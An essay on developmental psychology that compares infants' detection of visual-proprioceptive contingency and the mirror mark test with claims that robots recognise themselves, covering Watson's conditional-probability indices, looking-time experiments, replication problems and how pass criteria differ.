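# Infant contingency detection and mirror self-recognition as a yardstick for robots

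## Two infant abilities and a question about robots

Mirror self-recognition is the ability to recognise the image in a mirror as oneself. Psychologists have studied it in animals and young children for more than fifty years, mostly by secretly marking the subject's face and then watching what the subject does at a mirror. Several roboticists have also described robots that recognise themselves. Developmental psychology offers a yardstick for these descriptions because human infants acquire two abilities relevant to mirrors, about a year apart.

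Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, found that five-month-old infants can tell a live video of their own moving legs from a video that does not match their movements. Most children do not reach for their own nose when they see a spot on it in a mirror until they are about eighteen months old or older. The humanoid robot Nico labelled its mirror image "self" because the motion in the image matched the activity of its own motors.

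Such a robot's method looks like that of the five-month-old, but the phrase "recognises itself in a mirror" comes from research on the older child. Comparing the robot with the two children requires a fairly exact idea of what it means for an image to match a movement.

### Contingency and Watson's two indices

Contingency means that what a subject perceives depends on the subject's own actions. Infants also react when they watch one party respond to another, but Beier and Carey (2013) conclude that a distinct mechanism handles those cases.

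John Watson, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley and the second author of the leg-video study, spent much of his career on how infants might detect such a dependence. Watson (1997), in *Contingency and its 2 indexes within conditional-probability analysis*, compares four possible bases: contiguity (the effect comes close upon the act), correlation, conditional probability and logical implication. He argues that conditional probability is statistically the most powerful of them, partly because it supplies two numbers:

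- the forward index, P(effect follows | act), is the share of acts that the effect follows;
- the backward index, P(act came before | effect), is the share of effects that the act preceded.

In the Hungarian version of *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring*, Gergely and Watson (1998) call the forward index the sufficiency index and the backward index the necessity index. A forward index of 1.00 means the act always produces the effect, and a backward index of 1.00 means the effect never occurs without the act.

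Suppose an observer divides a session into 100 equal intervals, each long enough for an effect to follow the act that caused it, and counts the intervals that contain an act, an effect, or both. An interval might last a second or two for kicking legs and some minutes for crying and being comforted. The counts below are invented, but the situations with the mobile and the parent follow Gergely and Watson. The last column gives ΔP, another common measure, which is discussed later.

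| Situation | Act | Effect | Both | Forward index | Backward index | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant kicks before a mirror | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ribbon joins leg to mobile, still air | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same mobile, with a draught | 40 | 80 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Ribbon on right leg only, infant kicks with either leg | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
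| Infant cries, parent picks it up | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Infant kicks before an old recording of its legs | 40 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

With the draught, every kick still moves the mobile, so the forward index stays at 1.00. The backward index drops to 0.50 because the draught causes half the movements. When the ribbon is on the right leg only, the forward index drops instead, because left-leg kicks don't move the mobile.

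Gergely and Watson derive a rule from this inequality. When the backward index is higher, the infant may be grouping acts that produce the effect with acts that do not. Narrowing the class from "kicks" to "right-leg kicks" raises the forward index from 0.50 to 1.00, matching the backward index. When the forward index is higher, the infant should widen the class, in case something else it does also produces the effect. Widening will not help if the other cause is outside the infant's control, such as a draught. Gergely and Watson report that infants respond most often when both indices are fairly high and equal, as one would expect if infants followed the rule.

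The parent in the table answers 16 cries out of 20 and picks the baby up four times when it has not cried. Even a devoted parent misses some cries, which lowers the forward index, and sometimes picks up a contented baby, which lowers the backward index. Other people therefore typically produce high but imperfect values on both indices.

ΔP is the probability of the effect when the subject acts minus its probability when the subject does not; *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing*, for example, uses it in a learning task. In the case of the old recording, if the infant kicks in 40 intervals out of 100 and the legs on the screen also kick in 40, the two will coincide in about 16 by chance. Both of Watson's indices are then 0.40, although nothing on the screen depends on the infant, whereas ΔP is zero. A value of either index therefore means little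 unless one knows how often the act and the effect occur anyway. But ΔP, as a single figure, does not show which way the match is faulty. The values 0.33 and 0.50 do not reveal that the problem is a draught for one infant and a left leg that has no effect for the other.

Another limit of counting events is that a mirror and a mobile in still air get the same scores, though nobody would confuse the two. Bahrick and Watson explain the difference. A light that comes on with each kick depends only on when the kick starts. With a mobile on a ribbon, a bigger kick also gives a bigger swing and the rhythm carries over, but the swing is not a copy of the kick. A mirror or live video comes essentially as close to a copy as possible.

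A full measure of contingency therefore includes direction and form where these are relevant, meaning whether the leg the infant sees moves in the same direction, as far and as fast as the leg the infant feels. Rochat and Striano (2000), in *Perceived self in infancy*, call such a resemblance of pattern across the senses "intermodal form". Their example is a pianist, whose finger movements vary along with the intensity of the sound.

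A video that runs exactly two seconds late still follows every kick. Both its indices are 1.00 if the observer uses intervals long enough to catch the late movement, but they may fall to chance if the intervals are shorter. Whether a delayed image is contingent for an infant therefore depends on how long a lag the infant can bridge. Rochat and Striano credit Watson with suggesting that a perfectly regular lag of up to three seconds may still be compatible with perceiving the movement as one's own.

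Cigales (1997), in *Intersections of behavior analysis with cognitive models of contingency detection*, calls the evidence for the two-index model sparse as an account of what goes on inside an infant. Watson himself only hypothesises that humans acquire the bases of detection in order, starting with contiguity, then the forward probability, the backward probability and finally logical implication. Measurement may be part of the difficulty. Researchers who use the mobile usually track kicking over blocks of half a minute to three minutes, and *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* points out that infants in some studies reacted within 30 seconds, so averaging could hide a brief reaction. It seems safer to use the indices to describe the infant's situation than the infant's calculations, and used that way they apply just as well to a robot.

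### Proprioception and self-specifying information

Bahrick and Watson's infants told the videos apart even when they could not see their legs directly, so they must have compared the images with proprioception. Proprioception is the information from muscles, joints and motor commands about how one's body is placed and moving. The match between a movement as felt and as seen is called visual-proprioceptive contingency.

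Rochat and Striano regard proprioception as the sense most specific to the self, because nobody else can feel one's body move from within. When a woman's hand crosses her field of view, she sees and feels it move at the same time and by a corresponding amount. When another person's hand does so, she only sees it move. Similarly, a baby who touches its own cheek feels the touch in both its hand and its cheek, but it feels a stranger's finger only in its cheek.

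Such information is self-specifying, meaning that only one's own body can produce it. The idea owes much to the perceptual psychologist James J. Gibson, who held that information about the perceiver always accompanies information about the surroundings. "One perceives the environment and coperceives oneself," he wrote in 1979. Ulric Neisser built on this with the ecological self, the sense of one's body as a distinct thing that is located among other things and acts on them. He also described an interpersonal self, which develops through interaction with other people. In his account, both are implicit and develop from the start of life, long before a child can say anything about herself.

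Bahrick and Watson suggested that perfect contingency indicates stimulation from oneself and imperfect contingency indicates stimulation from elsewhere. Gergely and Watson add that infants past three months come to prefer high but imperfect contingency, the kind an attentive parent provides.

"Specify" here means only that, in ordinary surroundings, a perfect match hardly ever comes from anything but one's own body. The word does not cover how the infant interprets the match. The exceptions include a shadow, which keeps perfect time with its owner, and a rattle held tightly in the fist. A mirror image also moves exactly as the body does, but it appears behind a pane of glass, where the body is not. An infant could notice this match without drawing any conclusion about whose image it is.

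### The mark test and the ability behind it

In the mark test, an experimenter or parent marks a part of the subject's body that the subject can see only in a mirror, without the subject noticing. The subject passes by reaching for the mark on its own body. Gordon Gallup devised the test for chimpanzees, and Beulah Amsterdam independently devised it for infants. With children, the mark is usually a dab of rouge beside the nose, so the test is also called the "rouge test". Infants pass at about 20 months, according to *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

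The test is the usual evidence for mirror self-recognition, but it can give the wrong result. A child may recognize her own face and not respond because a red spot doesn't interest her, so Hoffmann and colleagues list motivation as a separate requirement for a response. They also describe a subject that takes the image for another individual with a marked forehead and then explores its own forehead as well. They would not count this as a pass, even though the subject touches the right place, and want experimenters to control for it.

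They also distinguish two ways a subject might recognize itself in a mirror. It might compare the face in the mirror with a stored image of its own face, or it might notice that the image moves when it moves. The second method relies on an ability that five-month-olds already have, and it works whatever the subject is wearing and however large the image is. To pass the mark test, however, the subject must also notice that the mark does not belong on the face, work out where the mark is on its own face, and want to touch it, and a child could fail at any of these steps.

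In his chapter *Detection of self* (1994), Watson adopts terms from the psychologists Michael Lewis and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn for two levels of self. The "existential self" is perceptual and depends on some detection mechanism that separates self from nonself, at least momentarily. The "categorical self" is conceptual, involves memory, and appears in behaviour that singles out features unique to the individual. Watson discusses only the existential self, which he considers simpler. The terms are convenient, but calling the infant's matching a "self" of any sort already takes a position on what that matching is.

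### Lean and rich readings

Reading a result leanly means crediting the subject with only the matching, learning or body control that the behaviour requires. Rochat and Striano describe a lean alternative to their own reading of the infant findings, in which infants merely distinguish some contingencies from others, whether or not these relate to themselves.

Reading a result richly means crediting the subject with a concept or representation of itself. On a rich reading of the mark test, the child who touches her nose has such a representation and has connected it with the face in the mirror.

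The same choice arises with robots. Hoffmann and colleagues sort earlier work on machine self-recognition by two strategies. Some engineers treat the robot's body as whatever is always present and have the robot learn what its body looks like. Others treat the body as whatever moves under the robot's control. A contingency-only robot uses only the second strategy, identifying an image as itself solely by the match between its motor activity and the motion it sees.

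Researchers can inspect the matching procedure in such a robot, which they can never do in an infant, so there should be little dispute about what the robot computes. People can still disagree about how to describe it. A modest interpretation is that the robot picks out the motion it causes. A more ambitious one is that it recognises itself, in the sense people mean when they say this of a toddler who wipes rouge off her nose. Anyone who prefers the ambitious interpretation has to explain why infants detect the match by five months but mostly leave the mark alone for about another year.

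## What infants discriminate in the first year: looking-time experiments

Five-month-olds cannot say whether the legs on a screen are their own, so the evidence that infants detect the match between their movements and the video comes from where they look. In preferential looking, an experimenter shows an infant two displays side by side and measures how long the infant looks at each. If a group of infants looks at one display longer than chance would explain, the infants can tell the two apart. Equal looking is harder to interpret, because infants may miss the difference or notice it and find both displays equally interesting.

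Earlier experiments had used infants' images of themselves. By Bahrick and Watson's account, Papousek and Papousek (1974) found that five-month-olds looked longer at a recording of themselves than at a live picture. Field (1979) found that three-month-olds looked longer at their mirror image than at another baby, although they smiled and vocalised more at the baby. Neither result showed that infants compare what they see with what they feel. A face in a mirror always returns the infant's gaze and its eyes never seem to move, so infants could distinguish it by the eyes alone. A recording from another occasion might contain more or less movement than the live picture, and infants could respond to that difference. The infants could also see their own hands, so they might have compared the image with their hands by sight alone.

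### Four experiments with legs

Bahrick and Watson designed their experiments around these problems. They seated each infant about 76 cm from two television screens, with a camera between the screens pointing at the infant's legs. They filmed only from the waist down, so neither screen showed eyes. They turned the camera upside down so that the legs looked as they do when an infant looks down at them, with the feet at the top and the right leg on the right. Every infant wore yellow booties and sat on a blue cloth. For four minutes, one screen showed the infant's legs live and the other showed a recording. An observer logged the infant's gaze without knowing which screen was live.

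| Experiment | Age | Whose legs are in the recording | Can the infant see its own legs directly? | Infants | Share of looking time spent on the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | Another infant's | Yes | 20 | .65 |
| 2 | 5 months | Another infant's | No | 20 | .66 |
| 3 | 5 months | Its own | No | 20 | .69 |
| 4 | 3 months | Another infant's | No | 29 | .47 |

A share of .50 would mean no preference. Each of the first three results is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .005 in the first experiment and p < .001 in the other two), and 51 of the 60 five-month-olds looked longer at the recording. The preference also stayed steady, at .66 in the first minute of the first experiment and .68 in the last.

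The recording in the first experiment was the live picture of the previous infant, who had sat in the same seat and watched the same kind of display. In this yoked design, almost every infant's kicking appeared once live and once as a recording. The recordings therefore contained about as much movement overall as the live pictures, so infants could not have preferred the recordings simply because they showed more movement.

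In the second experiment, Bahrick and Watson fastened a large bib from the infant's neck to a tray to hide everything below the waist. The infants could no longer compare the legs on the screen with their own, yet their preference hardly changed.

The infants might still have recognised their own legs by appearance. Their clothes showed above the booties, and infants differ in the shape of their legs and perhaps in how they kick. Bahrick and Watson thought this kind of recognition unlikely at five months, but it was worth ruling out, since Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, later found that infants can tell their own face from another baby's by three months. For the third experiment, Bahrick and Watson recorded each infant a few minutes before the test and played the recording beside the live picture. Both screens showed the same legs,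 clothes and booties, so the infants had little except the match with their own movements to tell the two apart.

This last control meant that the recording and the live picture came from different moments in the infant's visit. An infant might have kicked less during the test because it was tired of the seat, or more because it had relaxed. Bahrick and Watson saw no systematic difference, but they describe this as casual observation. The infants had also watched their legs live for four minutes during the recording and may have been bored with that display. But Bahrick and Watson point out that infants can be bored with the live picture in particular only if they can tell it from the recording. The first two experiments do not have these weaknesses, so the three together make a stronger case than any one of them.

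Yoking equalises the amount of kicking over a whole session, but not from moment to moment. If infants kick less whenever something holds their attention, an infant who looks at its live legs will see them slow down while the recorded legs keep moving. An infant that simply likes movement would then look more at the recording. A better test would show the infant two live pictures of its own legs, which slow down together.

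### Direction of movement

Rochat and Morgan (1995), in *Spatial Determinants in the Perception of Self-Produced Leg Movements*, ran this kind of test with 60 infants aged three months or four to five months. Both screens showed the infant's own legs live, so the timing was the same on each, but the spatial relation between the legs the infant felt and the legs it saw differed. One experiment varied both the orientation of the legs and the direction of their apparent movement, a second varied only the direction, and a third varied only the orientation.

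Both age groups looked longer at the view that swapped left and right, in which a leg moving to the infant's left appears to move to the right. They also kicked more while looking at it. If only kicks were counted, both views would score perfectly on both of Watson's indices, so infants who tell them apart must be using direction as well as timing. Rochat and Morgan say that direction "partially" determines how infants perceive their own leg movements.

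Other studies of the spatial match have found similar results. *Newborn Body Perception* (Filippetti, Orioli and colleagues, 2015) cites Schmuckler (1996) for the finding that infants detect a departure from the normal left-right direction, and Morgan and Rochat (1997) for the finding that they look longer at a view that does not match the movement.

Infants can match the leg movements they see to those they feel, even without seeing anything that looks like a leg. In *Visual‐Proprioceptive Intermodal Perception Using Point Light Displays*, Schmuckler and Fairhall (2001) showed only points of light that moved with the legs and feet, and tested 48 infants aged five and seven months in each of three experiments. Both ages detected the match when the lights were on the joints and the view was the infant's own. When the lights were away from the joints, the seven-month-olds still detected it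 and the five-month-olds possibly did. Neither group detected it when the lights were off the joints and the display was also inverted to give an outside observer's view.

A mirror also shows the body from outside, facing its owner, so infants who succeed with a camera that imitates their own view may not do as well with a mirror. But the display on which the infants failed combined an unfamiliar viewpoint with badly placed lights, so it is weak evidence that the viewpoint alone would make them fail.

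Infants can detect an imperfect match between the movement they feel and the movement they see. Schmuckler and Jewell (2007), in *Infants' visual‐proprioceptive intermodal perception with imperfect contingency information*, replaced the image of the leg with a fluorescent mobile. When the mobile was attached directly to the leg, it followed the leg loosely in time and space, and five-month-olds could still distinguish their own movement from another child's. When it was attached indirectly, the spatial relation disappeared, the timing became looser, and the infants showed no sign of detecting the match. Because the spatial relation and the timing changed together, the experiment does not show how much of each infants need.

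### Timing

Delayed video of an infant's own legs is a subtler mismatch than video of another infant's legs, because only the timing is wrong. *Discrimination Between Real-Time and Delayed Visual Feedback of Self-Performed Leg Movements* reports a test of whether infants detect such a delay at three, six and nine months. Infants first saw their legs live on two monitors, and after 60 seconds one monitor switched to a three-second delay. The three-month-olds looked equally long at both monitors. The six-month-olds tended to look longer at the delayed video, but only the nine-month-olds showed a statistically significant preference for it.

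The five-month-olds preferred a recording of their own legs to the live picture, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that infants become able to notice a three-second delay between six and nine months. If six-month-olds cannot connect a picture delayed by three seconds to their own movements, it should have been just as attractive to them as a recording. Perhaps they can connect it, as Watson's suggestion about regular lags would allow, in which case both the live and delayed pictures may have looked like their own doing. Or perhaps six-month-olds did have a preference and the experiment was too noisy to establish it.

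Shorter delays have an effect in a different task. *Infants are Sensitive to Self-induced Motion in the Environment* (Cai, Xiao and Gao, 2025) tracked the heads, instead of the legs, of 40 infants aged five to twelve months as they watched three coloured shapes move on a screen. One shape moved in time with the infant's own head, and the other two followed head movements recorded from earlier infants. This control is much like Bahrick and Watson's yoked recordings, but here the infants looked more at the shape that moved with their own head.

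In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues delayed the shape. The infants still favoured it at a delay of 150 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds, the bias was weaker in the early trials and grew in the later ones, as expected if infants needed time to pick up the lag. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that infants are sensitive to the match only within a time window. Their sample spans a wide range of ages and the work is so far a conference poster, so it is too early to treat 400 milliseconds as a limit for five-month-olds.

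### Why infants sometimes prefer the match and sometimes avoid it

As with the shapes, infants usually look longer at what matches in studies that combine sight with touch. An experimenter strokes the infant's face or legs while the infant watches a video in which someone strokes another face or a doll's legs, either in time with the touch or out of time. The infant could notice synchrony between the seen and felt touch, but this is not contingency in the sense used here, because nothing on the screen depends on what the infant does.

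*Self or (M)other?* (Maister, Hodossy and colleagues, 2020) summarises two of these studies. Filippetti and co-workers reported in 2013 that newborns preferred to watch a face being stroked in synchrony with their own. Zmyj and co-workers reported in 2011 that infants of seven and ten months had the same preference when watching a doll's legs. The newborns showed no such preference for an upside-down face, nor the older infants for a pair of wooden blocks, so synchrony with a touch was not enough to attract them.

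In their 2015 study, Filippetti and colleagues kept the timing of touch constant and varied its place. They tested 20 newborns, who were about 40 hours old on average. Each watched a video of an infant's face as a paintbrush stroked its cheek or forehead, eight times in a 90-second trial. At the same moments, an experimenter stroked the newborn's face in the same place or, in another trial, in the other place. The newborns looked at the screen for 47 per cent of the trial when the places matched and 35 per cent when they did not. The infant in the video was a stranger, and Filippetti and colleagues say they cannot know whether the newborns took its face for their own.

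They speculate that the preferences are opposite because a touch draws attention to one's own body, so an infant who feels a stroke looks for what matches it, whereas movement does not necessarily have that effect. This does not explain the result with shapes that followed infants' heads, because those infants preferred the match without being touched.

Infants' preferences can also depend on whether they know the person on the screen. Maister and colleagues showed 21 infants aged six to eight months a video of a brush stroking a woman's cheek, alongside a copy delayed by three seconds. An experimenter stroked the infant's cheek in time with one of the two. The infants preferred the synchronous video if the woman was their mother but not if she was a stranger. Maister and colleagues suggest that infants separate their own body less sharply from their mother's than from a stranger's. If so,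 a preference for synchrony is a poor guide to whether an infant regards a face as its own.

Bahrick and Watson offered several possible reasons why five-month-olds avoid the live video of their own legs. The infants may dislike seeing their legs displaced onto a television. They may find the video dull because it only repeats what they already feel and doesn't show a face. Or they may be turning their attention away from themselves and towards other people and things.

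All of these explanations start from the fact that infants can tell the displays apart, and a preference in either direction is equally good evidence of that. The direction shows only what interests the infant, which can change with age, the display and probably mood. An average near .50 may therefore result from two opposite preferences cancelling out, as may be the case for Bahrick and Watson's three-month-olds.

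### A shift at three months?

Bahrick and Watson ran their fourth experiment because they suspected that infants start to get bored with the live picture at some age. Younger infants, still learning how their movements relate to what they see, might find the live view of their legs fascinating. The 29 three-month-olds did not show this as a group, since their average of .47 did not differ significantly from chance.

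But few infants were near the average. Only three had shares between .4 and .6, while 14 were below .4, having mostly watched their own legs, and 12 were above .6. The spread was significantly wider than among the five-month-olds in the matching experiment. Bahrick and Watson suggest that infants of about three months are shifting from an interest in themselves to an interest in others, with some further along than the rest. They concede that individual infants may simply have favoured the left or the right screen. An infant who watches one screen for four minutes will get an extreme score even without noticing any difference between the two.

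Gergely and Watson built a developmental theory on this idea. They proposed that infants seek out perfect contingency for roughly the first three months, and so learn what their bodies are and what they can do. They also proposed that infants then come to prefer imperfect contingency, which directs them to the people who respond to them. Watson had already argued in the 1970s that infants form their first concept of a social object from imperfect contingencies.

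Several findings fit the theory. The newborns' preference for matching touch would belong to the first phase, and the five-month-olds' preference for the recording to the second. Maister and colleagues cite a study by Zmyj and Klein-Radukic in which six-month-olds whose parents reported more difficulties in social interaction looked more at their own live legs, as if they had not fully moved to the second phase. In Maister and colleagues' own study, the infants who most strongly preferred synchrony with their mother had less well-coordinated interactions with her.

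Other results fit the theory less well. The youngest infants in Rochat and Morgan's study were three months old and already preferred the mismatched view. Infants of seven and ten months preferred synchronous touch, and infants of five to twelve months preferred the shape that copied their head movements, although the theory predicts that infants should no longer prefer perfect contingency at those ages.

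The leg videos do not show that five-month-olds look for imperfect contingency, because a recording of another infant's legs is not contingent at all. The preference for it suggests only that they are not looking for perfect contingency. To show that they prefer imperfect contingency, an experimenter would have to offer all three levels, for example a live picture, one that follows most kicks but misses some, and an unrelated recording. The three-second delay does not fill the gap because it reproduces every kick.

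The shift therefore seems plausible when infants see their own moving legs, where there is some evidence of a change around three months. But too many of the later results conflict with a general change in what infants seek.

### How stable is the preference?

All of these arguments assume that infants reliably prefer mismatched legs in the middle of the first year. *Infants' sense of self revisited* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It reports two studies that again gave six-month-olds a choice between live and delayed pictures of the legs. Zmyj summarises what appear to be the same two studies in *Infants' preference for delayed visual feedback revisited*.

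In the first study, the researchers measured how much the infants moved their legs as well as where they looked. The infants did not prefer the delayed picture. More leg activity was associated with more time spent looking at it during the first minute, but not over the full four minutes. This association would make sense, because an infant that keeps its legs still for more than three seconds sees two identical pictures. The delayed picture could equally have made infants want to kick. Since the association appeared only in the first minute, it may also be due to chance.

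In the second study, the researchers tested another group of six-month-olds twice. This time the group preferred the delayed picture in both sessions, but how strongly an infant preferred it in one session did not predict that infant's preference in the other.

These two facts are compatible. If each of 100 infants has a 70 per cent chance of looking longer at the delayed picture on any given day, about 70 will do so in the first session and about 70 in the second, which looks like a solid result. But only about 49 will do so both times, while about 42 will switch and about 9 will prefer the live picture twice. These are the numbers one would expect if every infant had the same mild tendency and the rest were luck.

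Zmyj concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether groups of infants reliably prefer delayed pictures, and that there is no evidence that the preference is stable in individual infants. He advises caution about assuming stability in infant tasks generally, and particularly about assuming a stable sense of agency, the sense of being the one who produces a movement. Some researchers had interpreted the preference as evidence of such a sense.

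The group result bears on whether infants detect the match at all. Four measurements at six months have now used the three-second delay: one showed a tendency that fell short of significance, one showed no preference, and both sessions of the repeated test showed a preference. This looks like a real but weak effect that a single experiment can easily miss. These mixed results do not cast the same doubt on five-month-olds' ability to distinguish live legs from a prerecorded film, which Bahrick and Watson found in three separate groups and Papousek and Papousek had found with faces. However, Bahrick and Watson used the same apparatus in all three experiments, with only 20 infants per group. A large replication of the original comparison, preferably in several laboratories, would be more useful than another variation on it.

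The lack of individual stability is a bigger problem for studies that compare one infant with another. If an infant's score at one visit does not predict its score at the next, it is unlikely to predict much else. The reported link between live-leg preference and social difficulties at six months relies on such a comparison, so it now looks less secure. The problem also affects studies that follow infants into their second year. Klein-Radukic and Zmyj (2020), in *No evidence for infants’ contingency detection as a precursor of toddlers’ self-recognition*, found that early contingency preference did not predict later self-recognition, but an unstable measure could produce that result even if the two abilities were connected.

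An infant's looking preference can change even when its ability to discriminate does not. An infant who watches the delayed video of its legs on Monday and the live video on Thursday may notice the difference both times but want to look at something else. Preferential looking can establish that a group discriminates, but it is much worse at identifying which infants do.

### What the infant makes of the match

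The evidence on the whole suggests that five-month-olds detect the match between felt and seen movement. Bahrick and Watson left open two interpretations of this ability, which they could not decide between from their results. In the first, infants detect a relation that in fact specifies their own body, but they do not perceive it as specifying anything. They respond to it as a regularity, much as they might respond to a sound that keeps time with a bouncing ball. In the second, which Bahrick and Watson connect with the views of the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, detecting this relation already amounts to perceiving oneself, and has done from the beginning.

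The later experiments give some reason to doubt the second interpretation. Infants detect the match between their own movements and those of a mobile attached to their leg or a coloured shape that copies their head, though neither is part of their body. If detecting a match were enough for infants to take what they see to be themselves, they would also take the shape to be themselves, which is hard to believe.

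A defender of the second interpretation can reasonably reply that the infant perceives itself as the cause of the movement without identifying with the thing that moves. But the defender then has to concede that the infant has not recognized an image of itself, which would require discovering "that is me" and not only "I am doing that". A robot that detects only contingency raises the same question, since its own reflection and any object its arm happened to drag along would match its movements equally well.

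However, infants' responses also depend on what they are looking at. Their preference for synchronous touch disappears with wooden blocks and upside-down faces, and when legs are shown as points of light, their success depends partly on where the lights are placed. Rochat and Morgan interpret the sensitivity to direction as early detection of information that specifies the body as an agent situated in its surroundings, which would be more than a general ability to notice coincidences. Still, an infant could have learned from months of watching itself kick to expect the legs it sees to move as it feels its own legs move, without thinking that the legs on the television are its own.

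More looking-time experiments of the same design are unlikely to show whether infants only detect the match between their movements and the live video of their legs, or perceive their own bodies through that match. Either way, an infant would have reason to tire of the live video and look at the other screen.

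## The mark test in the second year: what passing and failing show

To pass the mark test, a child must reach for the mark, whereas a looking-time experiment only requires an infant to look longer at one screen than at the other. An observer can easily see whether a child reaches for the mark, but not why she doesn't.

### Gallup's chimpanzees and Amsterdam's infants

Gallup gave his chimpanzees about ten days with a mirror before he marked them. At first they behaved as if the image were another chimpanzee. Gallup reports in *Self-Recognition in Primates* that within two or three days they began to direct their behaviour at themselves, for example by using the mirror to look inside their mouths.

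This convinced Gallup, but he doubted that his descriptions would convince other researchers, according to Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*. He therefore anaesthetised the chimpanzees and painted one eyebrow ridge and the tip of the opposite ear with a red dye that they could neither feel nor smell. After they woke, he compared how often they touched the marks with and without a mirror. Meltzoff (1990), in *Foundations for developing a concept of self*, says that marked chimpanzees without a mirror rarely or never touch the marks. Gallup (1970), in *Chimpanzees*, concluded that the chimpanzees could recognise their reflections and that monkeys apparently could not.

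Amsterdam (1972) tested 88 infants between 3 and 24 months old. The children were awake, and *Just Before I Recognize Myself* (Filippetti and Tsakiris, 2018) reports that their mothers applied the rouge. Amsterdam reported that 65 per cent of the children aged 20 to 24 months recognised their image.

The two versions also led to different criteria for passing. Gallup compared how often an animal touched the marks with and without a mirror, so that an animal that often scratches its brow would not pass by accident. Heyes (1995) describes this comparison as part of the procedure for animals, and reports that only chimpanzees and orang-utans had touched the marks more often with the mirror. Psychologists who test children usually accept a single touch. This suits toddlers, who may wipe off the rouge with the first touch, leaving nothing more to count, but it makes a pass by chance more likely.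 Bard, Todd and colleagues, in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, point out that comparative psychologists have followed Gallup's model and its assumptions, while developmental psychologists have followed another.

### When a touch is misleading

Experiments with magpies show why a comparison without a mirror matters. Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021), in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, describe one study in which a few magpies passed. In a later study with a very similar procedure, most of the birds' mark-directed behaviour occurred in front of a non-reflective board. They may have felt the marks on their feathers, or touched them by chance. Without the board as a comparison, some of those touches would have looked like self-recognition.

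Children might also feel the rouge, or touch their noses because someone has just wiped them. Edison, in *The Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, reviews several checks on these possibilities. The mother usually applies the rouge as if cleaning the child's face, to avoid drawing attention to one spot. Brooks-Gunn and Lewis found in 1984 that children touched their noses no more often after a wipe than without one. Bullock and Lütkenhaus (1990) put unmarked children in front of a mirror, and none spontaneously touched their faces. Filippetti and Tsakiris marked each child's cheek about five minutes before the child returned to the mirror, and no child reached for the mark during that time.

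Edison even considers whether a child could see the rouge on her nose by looking cross-eyed. No researcher has reported a child doing so.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that a child wipes her face at the mirror only because she wonders whether she has a mark too. In work that Lewis and Brooks-Gunn published in 1979, some infants who saw a mark on their mother or another infant wiped the same place on their own face, and the psychologist Robert Mitchell argued that a child at a mirror might do the same. This is much like the false pass that Hoffmann and colleagues wanted experimenters to control for.

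Johnson had run such a control in 1983. He showed infants a television picture of either themselves or another infant, before and after a mark appeared on the nose. Infants of 18 months or older reached for their own nose when they saw themselves marked. Infants of every age seldom did so when the other infant was marked. If children checked their own faces whenever they saw a spot on someone else's, the two pictures should have had much the same effect.

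Johnson's result makes Mitchell's explanation unlikely for most children who pass, though it can't exclude it in individual cases. Edison also cites the embarrassment that often accompanies a pass as evidence that the child relates the mark to herself and not to noses in general. That evidence seems weaker, since a toddler may be embarrassed just by adults watching her. Still, if the experimenters have taken these precautions, a touch is fairly good evidence that the child has connected the face in the mirror with her own. Theorists disagree about what sort of self-knowledge this connection requires.

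### Pass rates by age

In the review *The development of self-recognition* (1984), Anderson concluded that some infants pass the mark test at around 15 months and most by 24 months. Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonnière put the median age of passing at about 18 months in *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II* (1996). Edison tested 90 children aged 15 to 23 months and found a sudden rise in passing at 17 months.

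Studies give somewhat different figures, partly because they count different behaviours. One of the earliest to follow Amsterdam was *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition during the first two years* (1974), which used her checklist of 34 mirror behaviours with 77 infants up to two years old.

| Study | Age in months | Share counted as recognising themselves | Basis for the verdict |
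|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20–24 | 65% | Amsterdam's checklist |
| *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition during the first two years* | 19–24 | 52% | Amsterdam's checklist |
| Asendorpf and colleagues, classic test | 18 | 45% | Trying to touch the mark |
| Asendorpf and Baudonnière's earlier study | 19 | 52% | Trying to touch the mark |
| Filippetti and Tsakiris | 18 | 58% | Trying to touch the mark, or staring at it with signs of shame or coyness |

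The last row shows how much the criterion can matter. A child who stares at the mark and looks ashamed passes in Filippetti and Tsakiris's study. Asendorpf and colleagues would have counted her as recognising herself only if she also tried to touch it. *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* also passes children who say their own name or use a first-person pronoun at the mirror. A toddler who has learned to answer "Who is that?" with her name could pass that version without touching her face.

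One session may also be too few to show what a child can do. Edison tested a further ten children every two weeks from 15 to 23 months and, by comparing them with the children tested only once, found practice effects on the mark test. Progress varied a good deal among children and within the same child. A child who leaves the mark alone at 17 months may therefore touch it two weeks later, partly because she has developed and partly because she has taken the test before.

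### Six steps to the mark

To pass, a child has to complete a sequence of steps:

1. She looks at the image in the mirror.
2. She takes it as an image of herself.
3. She sees that the mark does not belong on her face.
4. She wants to touch it, remove it or show it to someone.
5. She works out where on her own skin the mark is.
6. She moves her hand there.

Experimenters can check the first step, as Asendorpf and colleagues did by requiring each child to look at the image of her face at least three times. Experimenters may also notice if a child reaches for the wrong place. Otherwise, a failure looks much the same wherever the sequence stops, because the child looks into the mirror and does not touch the mark. A child who takes the image for a playmate gets the same score as one who knows she has rouge on her face and doesn't mind.

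As a hypothetical example, if 90 per cent of the 18-month-olds who reached each of the six steps managed it, about 53 per cent of all the children (0.9⁶) would pass. Nearly half would fail, even though each step stopped only a tenth of those who reached it.

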